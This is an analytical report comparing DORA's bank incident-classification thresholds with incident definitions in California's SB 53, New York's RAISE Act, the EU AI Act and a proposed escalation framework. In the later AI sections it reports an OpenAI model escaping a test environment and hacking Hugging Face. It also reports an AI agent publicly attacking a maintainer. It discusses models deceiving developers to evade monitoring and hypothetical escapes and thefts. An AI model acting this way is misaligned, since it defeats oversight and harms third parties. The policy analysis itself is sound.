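Duration and downtime was among the most common criteria met, which is also evidence against quick containment, because an incident that ends within two hours can't meet that criterion. Firms may have limited how far the incidents that met it spread, but they did not end them quickly.

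If firms updated their final reports properly, most of these incidents really did meet the thresholds with the low impact reported, so overestimates in the first hours do little to support the ESAs' explanation. A firm might expect an outage to affect 20% of its clients, notify its supervisor, and then fix the problem after it has affected only 1%. But the firm can then reclassify the incident as non-major, and the ESAs tried to leave reclassified incidents out of the data.

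The other explanation is that the thresholds are so low that incidents with little impact count as major. The figures on clients and costs fit this well, as do the complaints from banks. But an incident that affects 600 clients may be serious if the firm has only 700, or if those affected are pension funds. Reports on break-ins are also supposed to include cases in which nothing bad has happened yet. And some of the low numbers come from large events that the reporting system divides among many small firms.

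Both explanations can be true of the same incident, which may be small because the firm reacted well and still not be worth a supervisor's time. But supervisors may learn something useful from an incident that did little harm, for example if the same faulty software runs at a hundred other firms. The data so far support the view that the rule catches many incidents with little direct impact, but they don't show how many of those reports were useless.

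The ESAs or national supervisors could find out more from data they already have or could collect:

- **Combinations of criteria.** The ESAs could publish how often each pair of thresholds made an incident major. If many incidents qualified through downtime and geographical spread alone and affected no clients, the bar is probably too low.
- **Percentages of clients.** Firms already report the share of their clients that an incident affected as well as the number, which would separate small incidents from incidents at small firms.
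- **Earlier versions of the same report.** If containment explains the low impact, the numbers that firms expected at first should often be much higher than those in the final reports, and many firms should have withdrawn their classification.
- **Linked reports.** By grouping reports that share a cause, the ESAs could count events and add up the harm that each one did across all firms.
- **A sample of minor incidents.** Firms' logs would show whether the rule separates serious incidents from trivial ones.
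- **What supervisors did with the reports.** If supervisors rarely passed on, followed up or learned from a certain kind of report, the rule could probably do without it.

The ESAs plan to connect the reports with DORA's register of firms' contracts with IT suppliers, which should make the reports easier to link. The main aim is to identify incidents that started at the most critical suppliers.

### Different countries, different practice

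The ESAs found that firms and supervisors in different sectors and countries still applied the reporting rules differently, which they attributed to the system being new. The market transparency infrastructure sector consists of a few firms that collect and publish data about trades. One of them applied the criteria in its own way for much of 2025, which inflated the sector's total.

AFME, whose members are mostly large banks that deal with several supervisors, described the differences between countries in more detail in 2025. According to its paper, some national authorities told banks that the incidents they had reported weren't major and did not pass them on to the ECB and other authorities. Other authorities asked for reports on incidents that met only the threshold for economic impact, which the classification standard does not require. Some also wanted banks to include the normal cost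 of their permanent incident response teams, months before the ESAs published an answer on whether to count it.

So the rule appears to have caught too much for some supervisors and too little for others. Those who asked about purely financial incidents apparently want to hear about cases like the invented payment delay that cost a bank €5 million. The authorities that held reports back were in effect applying their own, higher threshold after firms had already prepared them.

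If those reports did not reach the ESAs either, the total of 3,383 is too low, and the true share of low-impact reports is higher than the published one, because the missing incidents are mostly ones that a supervisor considered minor. Incident counts would also be a poor guide to which country's banks are more reliable, because a supervisor who holds back minor reports makes its banks look better than one who forwards everything.

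### What large banks say about the rule

AFME argues that classification under DORA is "only loosely aligned with actual impact". Its members found that almost any incident met the threshold for geographical spread, because they run the same systems in many countries. Most had reported cross-border payment system incidents with little or no effect on clients. Members also struggled with the two-hour downtime threshold, for instance when a system that supports a critical function failed over a weekend.

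AFME's account comes from the firms that do most of the work and want it reduced, with no figures for how many of their reports were trivial. Their experience is also not typical of all firms, since more than two thirds of major incidents had no cross-border impact. But AFME's description of how a harmless incident becomes major matches the wording of the thresholds and the ESAs' figures on clients.

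AFME also says that the number of reports understates the burden. A bank has to check every incident against the thresholds, including the many it never reports. This work involves local offices, technical staff and people who approve the reports, some of them on call around the clock. To support its point, AFME cites 0.18 reports per firm as a monthly average, but the ESAs give that figure for the whole year, so the monthly average is 0.015. The objection that an average hides the load on big banks still holds.

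Weekend reporting seems to have particularly annoyed banks. Some authorities had nobody on duty, and the reporting portal was sometimes inaccessible. The intermediate report, due 72 hours after the first notification, often repeated the same information because nobody had learned anything new over the weekend. AFME asked for a deadline of three business days instead.

For the review of DORA that it expects in 2027, AFME wants three changes to the criteria:

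- Downtime would no longer count towards classification, and firms would report it only in the later stages.
- Economic impact would no longer count either, and firms would give costs only in the final report.
- An incident would have to affect at least three Member States, instead of two, to meet the threshold for geographical spread.

Dropping economic impact would probably change few classifications, because firms rarely reported significant costs, and firms would no longer have to estimate the criterion that is hardest to assess early. The change to geographical spread is also modest, since only about a third of the 1,056 cross-border incidents affected one or two Member States. At most about 350 would stop meeting the threshold. Many of the incidents that AFME complains about, in systems that serve a dozen countries, would still meet it.

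Dropping downtime would change much more, because it is one of the two most common criteria. If we again assume that each threshold has an independent 10% chance of being met, dropping both downtime and economic impact cuts the share of incidents that meet at least two from 11.4% to 5.2%. The real drop could be larger. The hypothetical outage that locked 15% of a bank's app users out for 130 minutes would no longer be major. An outage that lasted all day would not be either, unless it also drew complaints or press coverage or met another threshold.

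AFME's 2025 paper proposed the more moderate step of counting downtime only if it had a tangible impact. That would exclude weekend failures that nobody notices but still count outages that lock out customers. The rule would then need to define "tangible", and firms and supervisors already disagree about other undefined terms. A minimum number or percentage of affected users would be easier to apply.

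AFME also wants to abolish the rule on recurring incidents. Banks find it hard to decide which incidents share a cause, and AFME thinks other tools are better at finding such trends. But no other part of the test is designed to catch frequent short outages.

AFME's most useful question is what the reports are for. Supervisors who want to step in during an incident that could spread need a few facts quickly, about a small number of incidents. For statistics, they can wait for most of the data but need consistent reports that also cover smaller incidents. The ESAs use one set of thresholds for both purposes.

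### The plan for a single entry point

The reform that has advanced furthest would change where firms send their reports but keep the thresholds the same. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. Companies currently report cybersecurity incidents under several laws, including DORA, the NIS2 directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, describes a single entry point where a company would report once and the information would reach every authority that needs it.

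The European Central Bank (2026) supports simpler reporting in general but asked lawmakers to leave DORA out of this plan. It gave three reasons in its opinion of 10 March:

- A single portal would not reduce the work much, because a bank that suffers a data breach would still have to fill in different forms under DORA and the GDPR, with different definitions.
- A DORA report can set off crisis procedures, and another organisation and IT system between the bank and its supervisor could delay it or fail.
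- Banks and supervisors had only just paid for the new DORA system, so it would be better to gain experience with both systems first and connect them later.

The point about delay matters most for the largest incidents. A portal that breaks down during a widespread attack could use up the few hours a firm has to notify its supervisor. The first objection supports aligning the forms more than it supports keeping DORA separate. AFME's *Digital Fitness Check response* also favours an exemption for the financial sector over the Commission's reporting hub.

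The member states' governments now want one entry point in each country, instead of the single EU-wide one the Commission proposed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced this negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council also wants an EU-level information point, more harmonised notification and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position.

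National entry points would do little for a banking group that now reports to several national portals, something AFME complained about, among other things, in 2025. Neither version would merge the reports that dozens of banks file about the same outage, or settle whether a failure that nobody noticed on a Saturday should count as major.

Changes to the thresholds would have to come from an amendment to the classification standard or from the Commission's review of DORA. In the meantime, the ESAs plan to give national supervisors more guidance and follow up on overdue final reports. In 2026 they are also introducing an IT tool that checks reports automatically, which should prevent basic errors such as dates entered as amounts of money.

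## How frontier AI laws define a reportable incident

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU define reportable incidents by listing types of events, most without a numerical threshold, whereas a bank under DORA counts how many thresholds an incident meets. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

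### California's four incidents

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the act, contains the full wording. The act applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

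- Someone without authorisation accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

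The figures for which SB 53 is best known, more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, appear only in the definition of catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
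- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Lost share value does not count as property damage.

The figures directly limit only reports of catastrophic harm. They also affect reports of deception, because the developer must judge whether the model's behaviour made harm on that scale more likely. Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable if even one person is injured.

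The act does not specify whether the harm itself must exceed the figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a frontier model gives a criminal expert help with a chemical weapon, and the attack seriously injures 40 people. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model deceived nobody, so the attack could be reportable only as harm from a catastrophic risk. On the natural reading it isn't reportable, because the definition requires more than 50 casualties. A strict official could reply that more than 50 casualties were foreseeable and that the reporting rule requires only "harm", without repeating the figure.

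A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is of limited use as an early warning because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, harm must occur before the 24 hours can begin.

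The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

### New York's narrower second version

New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. They would have had to report a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt.

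The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the broader list with California's four incidents, almost word for word and with the same figures. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert.

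The deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has, so it can't gain time by delaying its decision. A bank can do so under DORA when the four-hour deadline runs from the bank's own classification. Penalties for large developers rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

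Incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to any part of the law. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers, so nobody has a standing duty to review California's definition of an incident.

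### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, it covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible.
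- Someone breaches duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights.
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

This definition applies to two separate reporting duties. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants, must report an incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if they establish that their system probably caused it. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office,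 the Commission's AI regulator.

In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft focuses on high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission published a reporting template for those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

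Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, financial firms covered by DORA would need an additional AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights. For example, a bank would classify an outage of its lending software under DORA, but would report under the AI Act if the software discriminated against applicants.

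The definition also fits frontier models awkwardly, because it refers to an AI "system" while Article 55 concerns models. *AI Act incident notification*, a commentary on the act, argues that extending the term to general-purpose models contradicts the definition. If a company builds a medical chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, the malfunctioning system belongs to the chatbot company, but the model's developer may know more about why it happened.

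### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the act, goes some way towards closing this gap. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider reports when the involvement of its model directly or indirectly led to harm, or when it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The deadline depends on the kind of harm:

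| Rule | Event | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Major incident | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness of the model's involvement |
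| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days after awareness |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days after awareness |

While an incident is unresolved, the provider must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the chapter's recitals, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A provider may combine similar incidents in one report, but there is no equivalent of DORA's rule that several small incidents can together count as a major one. Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, are not reportable by themselves and appear only as background data in reports on actual incidents.

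The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is unusual because such breaches are not among the harms in Article 3(49). The Code's definition of weight theft covers any unauthorised access to weights or transfer of them out of secure storage, even by the model itself. The definition does not require an injury, and so resembles DORA's stand-alone trigger for malicious access.

The chapter's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. A provider could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that already count as serious incidents, for example because they seriously harm property. A company whose weights have been copied still has them, so it could argue that no one has suffered such harm yet. But the inclusion of weight theft by name suggests that the drafters wanted providers to report it.

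The Code also applies to few companies. Its drafting chairs assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk obligations. But the act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed that level.

### Mostly lists, with one pair of numbers

| Law or code | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | Numerical cutoff |
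|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Unauthorised access to weights, or theft of or changes to them | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Loss of control | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Deception of the developer | No | Only through the definition of catastrophic risk |
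| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | An infringement is enough | None |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | None |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The breach is enough, if it counts as a serious incident | None |

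In practice, "the death of a person" differs a lot from a cutoff of 50, though one could call it a cutoff of one. The EU mostly uses adjectives such as "serious" where California and New York use figures, so a developer has the same problem as a bank applying DORA's undefined "high adverse impact".

Chinese rules instead require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users to the authorities, and to remove the content, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies' safety practices in November 2025.

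### The case for a single harm cutoff

None of these laws relies on a harm cutoff alone. A law that did, using California's figures, would require developers to report only incidents in which a frontier model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Such a rule is fairly clear, because a developer and a regulator can agree on a casualty count more easily than on whether harm to someone's health was "serious". California's legislature seems to value this kind of clarity. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews which models and developers the law covers, to aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Those instructions concern who must report, but the same reasons apply to what they must report. The legislature also wrote in its findings that "standardized, and objective reporting"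 is necessary. It did not explain why it chose 50 people or $1 billion.

Applying the cutoff also takes almost no effort. A developer's security team might deal with hundreds of odd events a week, such as a suspicious login or an AI agent deleting the wrong file, and could dismiss nearly all of them at a glance. Large banks, by contrast, complain that they have to check every incident against DORA's thresholds.

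Trivial incidents could hardly ever meet a threshold of more than 50 casualties. Many of the incidents reported under DORA did little measurable harm. A regulator who receives many such reports may overlook an important one, but a report of that many casualties would get attention.

Finally, the cutoff covers the harms that motivated the law. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks and to alerting the public to serious harms from the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Ordinary harms from software already fall under product liability, data protection and criminal law. If a report could also lead to a licence review, developers would have an even stronger case for a predictable trigger.

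A narrow trigger may also be easier to enact. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, the earlier frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed. In New York, the broad list of incidents was dropped during negotiations with the governor. Both cases fit the argument, but they don't show that the definition of an incident decided either outcome.

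### The report may come too late

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices the next day. In September the thieves use the model to help make a toxin, which kills three people in November. Under a rule with only the catastrophic cutoff, the developer never has to report. Under SB 53 as enacted, the theft becomes reportable in November, and the developer has 15 days to report it after discovering that it led to the deaths. The developer may never discover this, because it can't see what the thieves do with their copy. Under the Code of Practice, if the theft counts as a serious incident, the report is due on 7 March, when there is still time to look for the thieves.

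Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, after testing their own reporting criteria on ten AI incidents. They note that California's deception clause is the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU AI Act's definition that clearly applies before harm occurs. For stolen weights, they cite SB 53's whistleblower definition, which also counts property damage. The definition for reports to the state requires death or bodily injury, so their objection is stronger than they suggest.

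Defenders of a narrow trigger can reply that incident reports are only one source of information. Under SB 53, large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those documents can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it, but they are less useful when a theft has just happened.

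Triggers that don't require harm can produce too many reports if they are vague. New York's original example of a model acting without a user's request could cover many minor events, because AI agents now carry out long tasks and choose many of the steps themselves. The developer would have to decide each time whether the behaviour suggested a danger of critical harm. A theft of model weights is rare and easy to recognise, so New York could have kept it on the list while dropping the unrequested behaviour.

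In August 2026 OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" but asked California to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It meant conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. One of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, so OpenAI had a reason to appear cooperative. A monitoring requirement would not by itself oblige developers to report incidents.

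### Moderate harm stays below the cutoff

Gomez and colleagues accept that California's figures provide "clear trigger points", but object that they exclude moderate harm. Their example is a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but involves neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's other three incidents fill part of this gap, but mainly for physical injuries. If a model escapes its developer's control and steals $200 million without injuring anyone, the theft is not reportable as a loss of control, because nobody was injured, or as catastrophic harm, because the loss is too small. It would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. In the EU, a loss of that size would presumably count as serious harm to property.

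The words "single incident" in the definition of catastrophic risk also exclude harms spread across separate incidents. Suppose a faulty model gives dangerous medical advice, and over a year 300 people in different cities become seriously ill after following it. If each case is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold of 50 people. A regulator might treat the fault itself as the incident, but neither American law has a rule like DORA's for adding up incidents with the same cause.

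A defender can say that courts and other regulators already deal with these cases, and that a frontier AI law shouldn't duplicate their work. That argument is reasonable if the report is mainly meant to assign blame or compensate victims, but less convincing if it is meant to help the state learn about models. The state would learn a lot about what the next model might do from a $200 million theft by a model that escaped control.

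Lowering the cutoff helps with only some of these cases. A $100 million cutoff would make the theft reportable, but a theft of model weights would still cause no measurable damage on the day it happened.

### Nobody knows the total early

A developer can be sure that an incident meets a harm cutoff only after someone has added up the harm. Suppose an AI system, acting without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack on a shipping company and injures nobody. Known damage reaches $300 million after a week, $700 million after two months, and $1.1 billion after six months. In California, the developer could argue that there was no critical safety incident to discover until the sixth month. In New York, it would have to report earlier if it had good reason to believe that the damage had already passed $1 billion, but not if it only expected the damage to do so.

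DORA lets firms estimate their costs and counts those likely to exceed the threshold. An AI law could do the same, but the cutoff would be less simple to apply, since two honest people can make different forecasts. Bank staff can consult their own records, whereas an AI developer would often have to estimate losses at companies it has never dealt with.

Deaths are easier to count than damage, and an attack that kills more than 50 people will be in the news within hours. The state doesn't need the developer to tell it about the attack, but it may need to know whether a model helped, which a casualty count doesn't show. The developer still has to decide whether its model "materially" contributed and whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, in which case SB 53 excludes the risk. The casualty cutoff therefore leaves much of the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

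A regulator that sets a very high cutoff may also receive too few reports to judge whether the cutoff is right. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If it has reviewed none, frontier models could have caused no serious harm, developers could have missed harm that occurred, or harmful events could have fallen outside the definition.

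In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told the institute that its incident response includes escalation thresholds. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe publicly how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to publish a log of the events they decided were not critical.

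## A multi-criteria test tried on ten AI incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), who objected to California's thresholds, also designed an alternative. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, for example because one country can't contain it alone, and tries them on ten AI incidents. A national regulator deciding what developers must report would probably want a lower bar, but it faces many of the same design choices.

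They began with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, AI incident databases and the incident rules of other fields, including public health, nuclear safety, aviation and finance. DORA was one of their models. They kept a candidate if it mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be assessed with the information people would realistically have.

### Eight questions in order

An assessor answers a series of questions based on the criteria. The result is *escalate* (mobilise an international response), *alert* (give other countries information or support) or *discard* (take no international action).

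1. Was AI a causal factor? If it clearly wasn't, discard. If the evidence is unclear, keep the incident for now and investigate.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have the weights of a dangerous model leaked without confirmed containment, or has a developer lost the confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system? If any of these has happened, escalate, even if nobody has been harmed.
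4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, assess them together and add up the harm.
5. Is there harm in any of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in at least one? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions? If so, escalate. If harm is still spreading across borders, escalate if stopping it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
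7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Did an event nearly cause level 4 or 5 harm, through a failure that other developers' systems could share? If so, send an alert, and otherwise discard.

The question about root causes follows DORA's rule on recurring incidents, but with a broader definition of a cause and time limits shorter than DORA's six months. Incidents count as related if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical component, such as a model or dataset. The limit is 60 days if they share a type of use or a group of users, and 90 days if different models independently behave in the same harmful way. A single developer can reliably check only the technical causes, because checking the others requires data from its competitors.

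The triggers that do not require harm have a precedent in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Countries must notify the WHO of smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza, however few people are ill. DORA's stand-alone trigger for malicious access works similarly, although Gomez and colleagues do not name DORA's trigger as a precedent for these triggers.

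For other health events, the regulations pose four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread internationally, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? Two yeses oblige the country to notify the WHO within 24 hours. This is close to DORA's structure, with a count of two plus an exception for events that always matter. The AI framework keeps the exception but drops the count. Let A mean that AI was a cause, T that an immediate trigger applies, S that harm reached level 4 or 5, P that the spread requires an international response, and R that irreversible harm affects other countries:

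escalate = A and (T or S or P or R)

Once AI is a cause, meeting any one of the other four conditions is enough. The ESAs rejected this type of rule for banks because they expected it to cause overreporting. So although the framework considers several kinds of evidence instead of one amount of harm, it does not test DORA's way of combining them.

The question about spread is the most likely source of overreporting, because it sets no minimum severity. Suppose a chatbot recommends too much of an indigestion remedy, and one user in France and one in Spain feel ill for an afternoon. Under a literal reading, the framework escalates this incident. Under DORA, an effect in two countries meets only one of the two thresholds needed to classify an incident as major, and large banks still complain that almost every incident meets that one. Frontier models have users in far more countries than most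 banks do.

### What happened to the ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to each incident, then varied the details to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert, and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
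| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that other agents could repeat |
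| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible harm |
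| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible harm |

The Moltbook case shows what the near-miss question adds. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and could reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Moltbook closed the gap within hours, so the actual harm was only level 2 or 3. If criminals had used the tokens to move money, the incident would have escalated. Neither the actual incident nor the hypothetical one would meet California's casualty and damage thresholds unless the losses were enormous.

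Two of the three discards do not follow from the rules as written. Gomez and colleagues discard the targeting systems because they are military, but the framework has no military exclusion. They estimate the harm at level 5, so the case should have escalated, which would make the result six escalations, two alerts and two discards. They also discard the ricin case, in which nobody knew whether AI had helped, although under the first question assessors should keep unclear cases while they investigate. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" outcome.

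Before the school shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so the company may have been able to warn someone, but its model wasn't a cause of the attack. The framework therefore excludes the case, although the team also uses it to argue that developers may see danger before anyone can confirm harm. A rule that first requires the model to have caused harm can't cover a developer's failure to pass on a warning.

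The test can show where the questions are hard to apply, but not how accurate they are. The team that wrote the framework also picked the incidents and judged the answers, and it acknowledges that others might judge differently. Both Russian cases include the same entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, so the ten incidents are not fully separate. There was also no independent verdict on which incidents should have been escalated.

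The sample also contains no routine failures, so it provides no evidence about false alarms. The ESAs had a similar problem when they tested candidate rules only on incidents that firms had already reported.

### Level 3 several times over

The Grok case is the best illustration of how the questions work together. In January 2026, thousands of people used the chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The images appeared on the social network X. According to the appendix, which goes through the steps most fully, the assessment went like this:

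| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Yes, with high confidence |
| Is it in scope? | Yes |
| Does an immediate trigger apply? | No |
| Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, so assess the images together |
| How severe is the harm? | Level 3, in categories such as toxic content, rights and privacy |
| Does it spread across borders? | Yes, regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations, so escalate |
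| Is the harm irreversible? | Yes, nobody can recall the images, which also supports escalation |

The assessors stayed at level 3 even after adding up the harm from thousands of images. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that the severity question caught the case and that the total harm reached level 4 or 5. They also score the psychological harm case inconsistently, at level 4 in the appendix and no more than level 3 in the discussion. If one team can give the same incident different scores in one paper, a developer and a regulator working against a deadline will probably reach different scores too.

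Gomez and colleagues suggest that the scores might stay low because of the framework's severity scale, which comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research database of AI risks. The scale's numerical descriptions of level 4 concern tangible outcomes, so they do not fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories but, by the paper's account, level 4 in none. The framework has no way to combine scores, so an incident with level 3 harm in five categories ranks below one with level 4 harm in a single category. The paper calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this type of harm.

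The scale also takes no account of who is harmed. AI Forensics, which studied the Grok images, found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered depicted minors in sexual activities, but this did not raise the score. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity when victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. DORA is loosely similar in that harm to one "relevant" client can meet a threshold, but relevance depends on the client's importance to the firm or the market.

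A regulator could borrow DORA's count to solve the adding-up problem, for instance by escalating an incident that reaches level 4 in one category or level 3 in two. The payment rule that came before DORA worked much like this. But the more categories there are, the more incidents would qualify. If each of the ten categories had an independent 10% chance of reaching level 3, 26% of incidents would reach it in at least two. If each of DORA's six thresholds had the same chance of being met, 11% of incidents would meet at least two. Requiring level 3 in three of the ten categories would lower the share from 26% to 7%.

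The categories also overlap, as DORA's criteria do. One fake sexual image can count as toxic content, a violation of rights and a breach of privacy, so a test that counts categories would have caught the Grok case partly by counting the same harm three times.

### Other ways to score AI incidents

Other researchers have tried to quantify severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, each with 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5. The method extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. It treats the ratings as ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 3 but not by any fixed amount. A regulator therefore can't calculate whether two level 3 harms are worse than one level 4 harm and has to decide by policy.

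Assigning a weight to each level makes the decision explicit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for incidents involving self-driving vehicles, adapting a scale that road safety agencies use for crashes. It gives a "substantial" incident a weight of 10 and adds up the weights for each period. But 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor and only three were rated substantial, so the weights hardly separated them. The ratings also came from analysts' views on national security, which may not match the injuries in a crash.

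Most of the other scales are simple tiers. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, separates incidents, emergencies and crises. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed incidents, serious incidents and disasters. These labels may help officials communicate, but someone still has to decide which one applies. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no standard method for assessing the severity of AI incidents and recommended developing thresholds.

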